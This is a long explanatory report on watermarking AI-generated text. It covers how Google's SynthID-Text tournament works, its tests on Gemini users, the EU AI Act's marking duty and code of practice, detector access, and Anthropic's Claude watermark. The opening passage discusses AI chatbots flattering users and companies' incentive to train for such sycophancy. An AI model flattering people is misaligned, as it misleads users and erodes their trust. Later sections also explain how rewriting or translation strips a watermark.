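It is less certain that flattery brings in users. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the 1,604 participants rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. According to the paper, this gives companies a "perverse incentive" to train for flattery. But when Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic than usual, people found it slightly less useful and enjoyable. Users may like roughly the amount of flattery they already get, in which case competition would discourage companies from reducing it but wouldn't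 push them to add more.

HH, the withdrawn update, seems to be a counterexample, since users in OpenAI's test preferred it and it was more flattering than the version it replaced. But it also included changes to memory and more recent data, so its popularity may not have come from flattery alone. OpenAI has not published the A/B results that might separate these effects.

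## Google's SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini

SynthID-Text is a watermark for text written by Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, announced it in May 2024 in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*. That October, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024), published in Nature, explained how the method works and how Google had tested it. Google compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its chatbot's responses with and without the watermark, hoping that users would notice no difference. As far as Dathathri, See and colleagues knew, Gemini was the first service to watermark text on a large scale.

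### How the tournament chooses a token

SynthID-Text changes only the last step of generation, in which the system draws each token according to the model's probabilities. It does not change the model or its training.

Before drawing each token, the system uses a hash function to turn a secret key and the four most recent tokens into a number called a seed. The seed looks random, but the same key and tokens always produce the same seed. The system uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a series of scores called g-values. In the simplest version, each g-value is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

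Suppose a model is completing the sentence "For lunch she ordered", and the seed produces these scores:

| Token | Model's probability | g in round 1 | g in round 2 | g in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| pasta | 30% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| salad | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates. The system draws them from the model's own distribution, so likely tokens can appear several times. For example, it might draw "soup" four times and "pasta" and "salad" twice each, then pair them at random. In round 1, "pasta" beats "soup", "salad" beats "soup", "soup" meets another "soup", and "salad" wins a coin toss against "pasta" because their scores are equal. In round 2, "soup" beats "pasta" and "salad" meets "salad". In the final, "soup" beats "salad" and becomes the next word.

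The winner's scores were 0, 1 and 1. Anyone with the key can take the four tokens before "soup", compute the same seed and recover the same scores. The detector does this for every token in a passage and averages the results. Text written without the key should average about 0.5, since its writer couldn't know which words scored well. Text from the tournament tends to score higher. Detection takes little compute because it doesn't require running the language model.

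Google's researchers mostly used 30 rounds, which they call layers. Actually running 30 layers would require more than a billion candidates for every token, but software can instead calculate how each layer changes the probabilities. According to the formula in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), one layer changes a token's probability from p to p × (1 + g − r), where g is the token's score and r is the combined probability of all the tokens that scored 1. In round 1 of the lunch example, r is 0.5, so "soup" drops from 50 to 25 per cent, "pasta" rises from 30 to 45 and "salad" rises from 20 to 30. The next layer starts from these figures.

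The watermark slows generation only slightly. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, watermarking with 30 layers increased the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or by less than 0.6 per cent. Watermarking is more complicated in the many large services that speed up generation by having a small model propose several tokens for a larger one to accept or reject. Dathathri and colleagues developed two methods for this case. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow generation, while the other maintains speed but may weaken the watermark.

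### Green lists and distortion

An older scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, works like the earlier coin-toss example. The system uses the key and the preceding tokens to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list", then raises the model's raw score for every green token by a fixed amount before drawing the next token.

The problem with a fixed bonus is clearest when the model is nearly sure of the next word. Suppose that after "The Nile flows" it gives "north" a probability of 99 per cent and the wrong word, "south", 1 per cent. If only "south" is green, and the bonus multiplies its odds by seven, its probability rises to 6.6 per cent. If only "north" is green, the probability of "south" drops to about 0.1 per cent. The average probability of "south" over all four ways of colouring the two words is about 2.2 per cent, more than double the original.

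A tournament with two candidates per match avoids this. When "south" has the better score, it wins if the system draws it at least once, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. When "north" has the better score, "south" wins only if both candidates are "south", which happens one time in 10,000. In the other two cases the scores are equal, and the chance of "south" winning stays at 1 per cent. The average over the four cases is exactly 1 per cent. This works for any set of probabilities because g and r in the formula both average one half, so they cancel out.

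Google chose this setting, which Dathathri and colleagues call non-distortionary, for Gemini. In the distortionary setting, more than two candidates compete in each match. This makes the watermark stronger, but words no longer appear, on average, with the probabilities the model gave them. With three candidates, for example, "south" would win about 1.24 per cent of the time. A provider might accept this distortion if it valued detection more than quality.

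Even the non-distortionary setting needs a safeguard against repetition. If the same four tokens occur twice in an answer, they produce the same seed, and the watermark favours the same next word both times. Earlier research found that this could trap a model in repeating loops. SynthID-Text therefore uses repeated context masking, which skips the watermark whenever a four-token context has already appeared in the same answer. With this rule, any single answer has the same probability, averaged over the possible keys, as it would without a watermark.

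The guarantee does not cover several answers taken together. If a user asks for a slogan in ten separate chats, the watermark may favour the same words each time, so the ten slogans will probably be more alike than they would be without it. Google could reduce this by storing contexts across many answers, but that would take more computing and leave fewer tokens marked.

### How much evidence each token provides

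With one layer and two candidates, a short calculation gives the strength of the mark for any amount of choice.

First, add up the squares of all the tokens' probabilities. The result, written Σp², is the chance that both candidates are the same token. When they are, the match makes no difference and the winner has a g of 1 half the time. When the candidates are different tokens, the winner has a g of 0 only if both scored 0, so its g is 1 three quarters of the time. The expected score is therefore:

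1/2 × Σp² + 3/4 × (1 − Σp²) = 1/2 + 1/4 × (1 − Σp²)

For two equally likely words, Σp² is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the expected score is 0.625. For a 99-to-1 choice, Σp² is 0.9802 and the expected score is about 0.505, barely above the expected score for unmarked text.

Over T tokens, the average score of unmarked text varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√T, or about 0.035 at 200 tokens. Under the EU's code, text longer than 200 tokens should carry a watermark. The table compares three imaginary passages of that length, and its last row is for a detector set to flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts.

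| | Every choice is between two equally likely words | A quarter of choices are even, the rest 99-to-1 | Every choice is 99-to-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.625 | 0.535 | 0.505 |
| Standard deviations above 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Chance that the detector flags it | 89% | 9% | 1.4% |

The first passage stands out because unmarked text would score 3.5 standard deviations above average only about once in 5,000 passages. The last is almost indistinguishable from human writing. It would need about 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to provide as much evidence as the first provides in 200. The middle passage is more typical of ordinary prose, where grammar or the fact being stated leaves little choice for many tokens.

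### Adding more layers

One layer is too weak to detect the watermark in the middle passage, so real systems use many. Each layer has its own g-values and gives the detector another score for the same token, but it also leaves less randomness in the model's choice of token.

In the example of two equally likely words, their first-layer scores differ half the time, and when they do, the odds change from 50–50 to 75–25. This makes the choice less random, so the expected score falls from 0.625 in the first layer to 0.609 in the second and about 0.597 in the third. The extra layers still help because averaging more scores reduces the noise. Over 200 tokens, the expected distance from unmarked text grows from 3.5 standard deviations with one layer to 4.7 with two and 5.4 with three.

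Each added layer improves detection less than the one before. Eventually, adding layers makes detection by a plain average of their scores worse, because the last layers add almost as much noise as the first but hardly any signal. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) treats the model's uncertainty as a limited resource that each layer partly uses up. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that the evidence per layer must fall in all existing non-distortionary layered watermarks. In its experiments, weakening the individual layers improved overall detection, apparently because it left more choice for later layers.

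A detector can also give more weight to the early layers, as *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a different watermark, does when it tests SynthID-Text. In most of their own tests, Dathathri and colleagues used a more elaborate scoring method trained on marked and unmarked text. They also let the detector return no verdict when a score fell in the uncertain middle range, which keeps error rates low but leaves some texts undecided.

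Google DeepMind researchers compared SynthID-Text with Gumbel sampling, then the best non-distortionary method, on answers from three small open models to questions that called for an explanation. They used human-written answers to similar questions for comparison. At the same text length and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, SynthID-Text detected more of the watermarked answers. Its advantage was greatest when the models' next words were highly predictable and shrank as they became less so.

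### The live test on Gemini users

To test whether the watermark made Gemini worse, Google sent a random fraction of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. It then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01 per cent higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02 per cent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Google then used the watermark in Gemini and Gemini Advanced, the paid version at the time.

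This design suited Google's question well. Random assignment meant the two groups of queries should have been alike, and real users made a much wider range of requests than a laboratory test could include. If the watermark had made answers noticeably clumsy, a sample this large would very probably have shown it.

Google also ran a smaller study in which raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions. The raters judged grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality, and had no significant preference on any of the five. Google published the answers and ratings, so others can check the results.

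Google did not do the same for the live test. Nemecek and colleagues point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that the company ran that test itself and reported only totals, so nobody outside it could validate the result. The two published differences also don't match, which is slightly puzzling. Google's researchers define both rates as shares of all up and down ratings, so a rise in one should equal the fall in the other. Rounding might explain the mismatch, or the figures may be relative changes, but readers can't tell which without the counts.

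An average can also hide a problem that affects few people. If 1 per cent of the ratings were for answers in a particular language, and the watermark cut approval of those answers by one percentage point, the overall rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. The same applies to any other small category, such as answers about a rare programming language.

Users also can't mark down errors they haven't noticed, as with New York's chatbot. Someone who receives one answer doesn't know whether the next person's answer has become more similar to it. Only other tests could show whether code still ran or facts were still right. Google did run automated benchmarks and found no significant loss on them.

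Later research has produced mixed results on quality. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, compared watermarked and unwatermarked texts from three open models in 11 languages. SynthID-Text was one of the two watermarks, out of six, that changed the output most, and English was never the worst-affected language. By contrast, the 2026 test in *Watermarks Without Verification* found no effect on English prose beyond the variation expected from rerunning the model.

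These findings may be consistent with the non-distortionary guarantee, which holds on average over all possible keys, whereas a real service uses particular keys. If a common phrase appears in thousands of answers under the same key, the watermark may push all of them towards the same next word. Word choice across the collection can then shift even though no single answer looks odd. A measurement that compares collections of text would detect this shift, but a user rating one answer would not notice it.

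### Where the mark is weak

Like other text watermarks, SynthID-Text is weakest in short or predictable texts. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) notes that a system usually leaves a weaker watermark in code than in stories.

With the same settings, the watermark could become harder to detect as Gemini improves. Dathathri and colleagues observe that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer candidates for the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow the range further. Google could compensate with the distortionary setting, but it would then lose the guarantee on quality.

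They also reported that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages, but in the language audit, Nemecek and colleagues found this only on base models, which simply continue a text. There, the detector caught at least 99 per cent of marked passages in every language, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. On versions trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, the average detection rate across languages was between 60 and 94 per cent, depending on the model, and the rate in the lowest-scoring language was between 42 and 79 per cent. The texts were no longer than 200 tokens, and the models were much smaller than Gemini, so Google's product may do better or worse.

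The cause of this drop is unclear, because neither of the audit's main explanations fits SynthID-Text well. The first is detection thresholds, but giving each language its own threshold hardly changed SynthID-Text's results. The second is that instruction-tuned models have more choice of words, which supposedly brings marked and unmarked scores closer together, but more choice should make the watermark stronger.

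Differences between languages are easier to explain. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) starts from the idea that grammar determines how much choice a writer has at each position. After the German preposition "mit", for example, an article must be in the dative case, which rules out several forms that would be possible elsewhere. The audit found that the differences also depended on how reliably a model kept to the language of the request.

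Rewriting removes the watermark because each token's score depends on that token and the four before it. Replacing one token can spoil up to five scores, its own and those of the next four tokens, whose seeds will no longer match. The watermark in a long passage can survive a few such changes, but a full rewrite leaves hardly any of the original five-token runs intact, and a translation leaves none.

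Improving the tournament sampling would not help detect text from models that do not use it, including open models whose users have switched the watermark off. Dathathri and colleagues therefore describe watermarks as a complement to other kinds of detection.

### Measuring collections instead of single texts

Susser and colleagues argue that these weaknesses matter less if publishers or researchers use watermarks to measure how much marked text is entering a whole field, such as scientific preprints, rather than to check whether a model wrote a particular essay. They compare this to testing a town's wastewater for a disease instead of testing every resident.

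The arithmetic supports them. Take 1,000 texts of 200 tokens, and suppose that 100 of them are marked and resemble the middle passage in the table. Each marked text lies only about one standard deviation above average, so accusing any one writer would be reckless. But the average of the whole collection would be about three standard deviations above 0.5, even with a single layer. (This assumes that the detector counts a repeated phrase only once, because every copy of it gets the same scores.)

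The result would still be a lower bound on AI use, since it would miss rewritten text and text from models that don't watermark their output. Someone with the key would also have to run thousands of checks, and for Gemini's text only Google can do that or allow it.

### Text marking and the detector in late 2026

Google published the code for SynthID-Text in October 2024, and other developers can use it to watermark their own models' output. They can't use it to check Gemini's output without Google's keys. Google keeps these keys secret because anyone who had them could forge the watermark, or edit a text until its score fell below the detection threshold.

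In May 2025, Google announced a portal for checking several kinds of content, including text (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*). At first only selected testers could use it. Google opened it to everyone in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*), but by then it no longer accepted text. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) lists 20 accepted file formats, all for images, video or audio. The portal looks for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and its terms forbid bulk checking by software. The checking feature in the Gemini app also doesn't accept text, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

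For a while it was hard to find out which of Google's text carried the watermark. The company had publicly described text watermarking in the Gemini app and on its website, but many businesses use the models through an API, which connects their own software to Google's. In 2026 a developer of a small European game asked about this in a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* The developer needed to know in order to comply with the AI Act and could not tell from the API's responses.

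A Google employee replied that text from the API had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. In August the same employee corrected this, saying that the text did have a watermark, as did text from AI Studio and Antigravity, two of Google's developer tools. Another user asked when the watermarking had started, and Google later replied that it does not publish activation dates for individual models. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, but the developers in the thread had no way to detect it.

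Google signed the EU's code on marking AI-generated content in July 2026, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, cited SynthID as part of Google's work on transparency. In the forum thread, however, Google confirmed that the public has no tool for checking text from its hosted models. It is privately testing a detection service for business customers of Google Cloud, but the service so far covers only images. Support for text is in development and has no release date.

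## The European Union's duty on AI providers to mark text and make it detectable

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and to make sure it is detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. These are separate duties, since a watermark that nobody outside the provider can test for would meet only the first. The game developer who asked Google about its watermark was trying to comply with this article.

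A studio that sells a text-generating game under its own name is a provider, even if Google built the model. The studio can rely on a watermark Google has already put in the text, but it remains responsible if the mark is missing.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December to comply. These included most of the chatbots people used that summer, as Ball notes in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026). A provider that doesn't mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The percentage is the higher figure for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

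### The exemption for assistive editing

Article 50(2) does not apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A spelling checker clearly qualifies. A chatbot is harder to classify because it can correct the commas in one letter and write the next from scratch. Rewriting a letter in a friendlier tone is harder still, since the meaning stays the same while most of the words change. Article 50(2) also exempts some uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.

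The European Commission paid for an independent study of text marking, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), published in May 2026. The study found no definition of assistive use in Article 50 and no reliable way to measure it. Puccetti looked for guidance in the rules of computer science conferences, which generally accept a model's help with grammar but favour disclosure if the model contributed ideas. Those conferences leave hard cases to editors, whereas a chatbot would need software to make the same judgement about every answer.

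A provider may find it easier to watermark all the text its model produces. When the model only corrects commas, it chooses few words, so the watermark would usually be too weak to detect. If it rewrites a text to sound friendlier, the watermark could be detectable, even if the law did not require one.

### What the Commission's study compared

Puccetti compared signed metadata, watermarks, providers' logs and forensic detectors with a fifth method, structural marking, which changes the model's parameters so that its text carries a statistical pattern. A provider can do this by including watermarked text in the training data. In one experiment he cites, marking 5 per cent of the data was enough to make the model's output detectable, and another method needed only 1 per cent. A provider can also add a little random noise to some of the parameters.

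Structural marking is mainly useful for models that people can download. Anyone who runs such a model can delete the code that applies an ordinary watermark, but removing a structural mark takes further training and powerful hardware. A structural mark gives a weaker signal, however, so detecting it requires a longer text.

Puccetti rated each method on five-point scales, with 5 the best.

| Method | Accuracy | Short texts | Surviving edits | Range of subjects and styles | Resistance to imitation | Use by other organisations |
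|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Watermark | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Provider's log | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Structural marking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Forensic detector | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

These scores are his judgement of published research, not the results of new tests. The top score for metadata holds only if it is still attached to the text, and copying often removes it.

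He concluded that no single method meets all the requirements of Article 50. Part of the problem is that two of the requirements conflict. A mark should survive editing, or anyone can remove it by changing some words. But if a watermark survives editing, someone can change "take two tablets" to "take twelve tablets" in a watermarked answer, and the dangerous advice will still appear to come from the provider. Signed metadata would expose the change, because the signature would no longer match the text. But an attacker can delete the metadata and leave the watermark, so using both methods does not fully solve the problem.

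Researchers also disagree about how durable a watermark can be. Puccetti cites a 2024 proof that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any strong watermark without making the text worse. Another group tested that attack in 2025 and found that watermarks could withstand it in practice. Article 50(2) requires providers to meet its standards only "as far as this is technically feasible", so a provider could cite the proof to argue that it cannot do better, and a regulator could cite the 2025 tests in response.

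Puccetti recommended different methods for different uses. General chatbots could combine metadata and watermarks, perhaps with logs and forensic detection. He preferred metadata for sensitive documents such as medical reports, and structural marking for downloadable models.

### What the code requires for text

The European Commission's voluntary code, published on 10 June 2026, sets requirements by format instead of by use. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. Section 1 of the code is for providers.

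If a system produces a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or Word document, the provider must watermark the text and attach a signed record stating that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. Free-form text can't carry the record, so a watermark alone is enough, and texts under 200 tokens don't need one.

If an employee asks a chatbot for a 600-token summary of a meeting, the summary needs only a watermark in the chat window. If the employee exports it from the chatbot as a PDF, the file also needs signed metadata. A 100-token summary would need no mark in the chat window, and would need only the signed metadata if exported as a PDF.

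The classification of web pages is less clear. The code's glossary gives HTML files as an example of text in a container, but text shown on a website as an example of free-form text. A provider whose system writes web pages could probably argue for either classification.

The drafters chose 200 tokens because they believed watermarks could reach "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and they expect the limit to fall as methods improve. Judging by OpenAI's results for passages of that length, reliability is indeed only basic.

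A log can supplement these marks but can't replace them, even though Puccetti rated logs at least as high as watermarks on every measure in the table except use by other organisations. The main objection is privacy. He argues that if a provider stored everything its system writes, users couldn't exercise their right under EU data protection law to have their conversations erased.

Providers must also try to preserve metadata already on a user's file, and their terms must forbid people to remove it. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation is enough. The code encourages, but does not require, companies that build models to add watermarks at the model level, which would help the small firms that use those models.

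### The four tests and who runs them

Article 50(2) requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The code applies these requirements to a provider's methods as a whole, so metadata can make up for a weakness in the watermark. For free-form text, however, the watermark usually has to meet them on its own.

| Test | What the provider must show |
|---|---|
| Effective | People can get a detection result and understand it |
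| Reliable | The detector makes few errors on unaltered content, across different lengths and subjects |
| Robust | Detection still works after ordinary changes and plausible attacks |
| Interoperable | People can check content whichever provider's method marked it |

In Puccetti's study, "effective" instead refers to how accurately a method separates AI text from human writing. The code treats accuracy as part of reliability and has no numerical measure of effectiveness. A company that calls its detector effective may therefore mean only that people understood the results page.

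The code sets no maximum error rate for the other tests either, so, as with NIST's framework, whoever applies it must decide what result is acceptable. For example, the robustness test covers ordinary changes such as replacing words, paraphrasing, and translating a text into another language and back. OpenAI's own tests showed that replacing words with synonyms can badly weaken its watermark. One regulator might decide that such a watermark fails the test, while another might accept it because nobody can currently do much better.

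Providers must run the tests before they put a system on the market and regularly afterwards, under conditions that resemble real use. Until there are recognised benchmarks, they may use their own. They may bring in independent experts, particularly to attack the watermark. Each provider must document how it complies. If national regulators make a reasoned request, the provider must show them the documents and give them access to its marking and detection tools.

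This gives regulators a power to inspect that nobody outside Microsoft or OpenAI has over those companies' voluntary reviews. But providers don't need a regulator's approval before launch. The code also doesn't require them to publish their error rates, so most outsiders still can't tell how well a watermark works.

### Who may use the detector

A provider that signs Section 1 must supply a free way to check for its marks. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who run very large numbers of checks if the service is expensive to operate. If the public may see the content, they must normally be able to use the detector.

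As an exception, a provider may let only verified experts with a legitimate need use its detector for free-form text, because watermarks in such text are less reliable and the results could mislead people. These experts include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools, universities and civil society groups. The restriction is supposed to end once better detectors become standard, but it has no fixed end date.

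OpenAI's application process broadly fits this exception, although the code requires OpenAI to give qualified experts access, which limits its freedom to reject them. Google's position is less clear, because it has signed Section 1 but has not said when outsiders will be able to check its text. The code allows Google to keep its text detector from the public, but journalists and researchers should have some way to use it. Google may have arranged this access privately.

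Ball, who writes technical documentation, calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency" because software can read the mark but the person looking at the content learns nothing from it. Under Article 50, people should also receive clear information by the time they first see the content, and a detector that most readers can't use does not give them that information. Opening the detectors to everyone would also have a drawback, since many users would treat a positive result as proof. Readers who can't check a watermark have to depend on a visible label, which is mostly the publisher's responsibility.

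The code reduces the risk of misunderstanding by requiring each detection result to state, where technically feasible, whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or another method. Users can request a signed copy of the result with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of the text, which would let a newspaper prove later what the detector had reported. The provider must delete the submitted text immediately after the check. If the provider replaces its detector, the new one must also recognise older marks.

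A provider may add a forensic detector to look for text that has lost its mark, but can't use one to meet the marking duty. The drafters judged these detectors not "mature enough" for the quality requirements of Article 50(2). Puccetti gives several reasons: a detector trained on news articles may fail on poems, paraphrasing often defeats detectors, tests on carefully selected texts overstate how well they work in real use, and developers can train a model specifically to fool them. Other organisations may still use forensic detectors, but anyone who relies on one to judge a person's work is using a method that the drafters considered insufficient even for providers, who know the models best.

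### Finding the right detector

Someone who suspects that AI wrote an email usually doesn't know which model was used. Each company's watermark needs its own detector, so the person might have to try dozens. Section 1 of the code therefore requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. The AI Act does not set this deadline.

Signatories can choose a standard way to send a text to several companies' detectors, a shared detector open to any signatory, or a public "signpost" in the content that identifies the right detector. They may also use another solution if it works comparably well. Puccetti had proposed something close to the first option, a central website that would check a text for signed metadata and, if it found none, send the text to each participating provider.

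Checking a text with many detectors makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked texts, the rate OpenAI used in its tests, and that their errors are independent. If a website sends a person's own writing to ten detectors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. With 100 detectors it is 63 per cent. To keep the overall chance at 1 per cent, each of the 100 would need a false-positive rate of about one in 10,000, and the stricter threshold would make each detector miss more marked text. Puccetti notes that a provider with heavy traffic might want a rate below one in a million.

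A signpost avoids most of these false alarms because the website runs only the detector that the signpost identifies. But in free-form text, the signpost would probably have to be encoded in the choice of words or in invisible characters. Invisible characters are easy to delete. A signpost in the choice of words would compete with the watermark for the limited word choices available to the model, and the code forbids any solution that weakens the other watermarks. Signposts may therefore suit images better than text.

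### The July guidelines and the signatories

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) followed six weeks after the code. The code explains how to mark content, while the guidelines interpret the law, including who it covers, what the exemptions mean and how a company can show that it complies. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects the guidelines to be the main reference for national regulators.

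The guidelines settle less about the technology. According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission kept its technical advice very general and did not identify any single method that meets the AI Act's standards. The guidelines' legal status was also unsettled at first. The Commission approved the text on 20 July but said that it would formally adopt the guidelines once every language version was ready, and that they would apply only from then (European Commission, 2026). The duty may therefore have taken effect before the official guidelines for interpreting it did.

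The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Signatories can now rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, although the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that do not sign have to show that their own methods are good enough, and the Commission warns that different national regulators will assess them individually.

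According to the European Commission's list, 266 organisations had signed at least one section by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed Section 1 and 219 had signed Section 2, which covers visible labels, so 56 had signed both. The signatories of Section 1 include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Cohere, as well as an airline and the provincial council of Barcelona.

The number of signatures is a poor guide to how much generated text will carry a mark, because a few companies produce so much of it. Of the nine widely used chat systems listed in Puccetti's study, five come from companies that have signed (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Command R). DeepSeek and the developers of three open research models have not signed, but they may still have to comply with Article 50(2) if they offer a system in the EU. Downloadable models are probably the larger gap, since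 a user can run one at home without a watermark and a regulator would be unlikely to find out.

### Enforcement by December 2026

National market surveillance authorities enforce the marking duty. Poland's authority began work on 28 October and was the first in the EU to be fully set up, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the Polish digital ministry. The authority can inspect companies, set deadlines for fixing violations, order companies to stop using a system and impose fines.

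That was nearly three months after the duty began, so newer systems seem to have spent their first months under the law without a fully operating enforcer anywhere in the EU. The duty had applied to older systems for only three days by 5 December, too soon for a finished case. 凤凰网 also reports that the EU was still working on common technical standards for marking and on detailed rules for making detectors work together. Without those standards and rules, a regulator would have to decide for itself whether a watermark was weak enough to justify a fine.

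### Measuring a whole field instead of judging one text

Susser and colleagues argue for measuring AI use across whole fields, partly because of how people interpret statistics. A professor who hears that an essay has a 68 per cent likelihood of containing AI text may treat that as proof of cheating. In court, experts could dispute the figure, but most other institutions have fewer such safeguards. If a university instead measured AI use across all its students, it could respond by changing how it assesses them.

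Their other example is arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. After an overwhelming rise in AI-written submissions, it stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. ArXiv based that decision on a rough assessment, and a watermark could have provided figures.

A detector that answers only yes or no is good enough for this, as long as its error rates are known. If *p* is the share of papers with a watermark, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share that the detector flags is:

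*q* = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Rearranging gives *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). Suppose a detector with a true-positive rate of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent flags 890 of 10,000 papers. The estimated share is (0.089 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 10 per cent. About 90 of the flagged papers would have no watermark, so punishing an author on this evidence alone would be unfair, but the estimated share would still be about right.

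The code already helps with this kind of research. Universities, independent researchers, journalists and civil society groups must get free access with no limit on the number of checks, so a team could legitimately test all 10,000 papers. The interoperability rules should also make it easier to look for several companies' watermarks at once.

In other respects the code is still designed for checking one item at a time. Providers don't have to report how much marked text they find, and websites don't have to give researchers a representative sample of what they host. Providers must measure their detectors' error rates, but researchers need to see those rates to use the formula. The rates must also apply to the texts being studied. If the authors had edited their papers enough to cut the true-positive rate to 40 per cent, the detector would flag only 490 papers, and a researcher who still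 assumed a rate of 80 per cent would estimate 5 per cent instead of 10.

Trends would be even harder to interpret. OpenAI's watermark is on by default only in the EU, so the share of marked papers on an international website would depend partly on where the authors live. A fall in that share could mean that researchers were using AI less, or that they had switched to a model without a watermark. Field-wide measurements also can't distinguish papers that a model polished from papers it wrote.

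Susser and colleagues expect less resistance to this approach, since authors have little reason to remove a watermark if nobody will punish them for it. That is plausible, but a university that gets access to a detector to study AI use across its courses could later use the same detector on one student's essay. The code requires "a legitimate need" for access but doesn't limit schools and universities to measuring overall AI use, so students would have to trust the university not to use the detector against them.

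## Claude's text watermark and the dispute over what outsiders can verify

Google had watermarked Gemini's text for two years with little public reaction. But when Anthropic announced a watermark for its Claude models in August 2026 to comply with the AI Act, users complained that it would spoil Claude's writing, break its code and identify them. Anthropic said the watermark would do none of these things, but people outside the company could check very little of what either side claimed.

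News of Claude's text watermark first appeared on a support page. In *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*, Keverenge (2026) reported on 11 August that Claude models launched on or after 2 August would watermark their text worldwide, and that older models would follow. Three days later, Anthropic explained the method in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, in which a secret key and the preceding few words determine choices that the model would otherwise make using a random number.

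Users can't switch the watermark off. Many who complained lived outside the EU and asked why a European law should affect them. Anthropic replied that it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". OpenAI later limited its own default watermark to the EU, so at least one large provider can evidently apply a watermark by region.

### What the watermark covered by December

On 3 December, the day after the AI Act's deadline for older systems, Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with a text watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark applies in Anthropic's apps, in its coding tool and in software that other companies build on Claude. For nearly all the models, it also applies when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

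Anthropic warns that text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark if developers change temperature, top_p or top_k from the default. These settings control how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. On 10 November, an earlier version of Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gave this warning only for Sonnet 4.6.

Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata with a free tool, but the text detector is in "private preview", so organisations have to apply to use it. Anthropic lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups as eligible. It also accepts "select enterprises" that have to check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. The word "select" was not there in November, so Anthropic may have become more selective about businesses.

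Access to the detector is narrower than some people expected in August. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who proposed an early watermark of this kind while working at OpenAI in 2022, welcomed the announcement in his blog post *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*. He understood Anthropic to be promising a detector for everyone, which his academic colleagues had been begging him for. Anthropic still says it plans to widen access but gives no date.

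### Involvement and authorship

Anthropic says a detected watermark can show only that Claude was probably involved with a text at some point. The mark's strength depends on how many words Claude chose, which can be a poor guide to who did the thinking.

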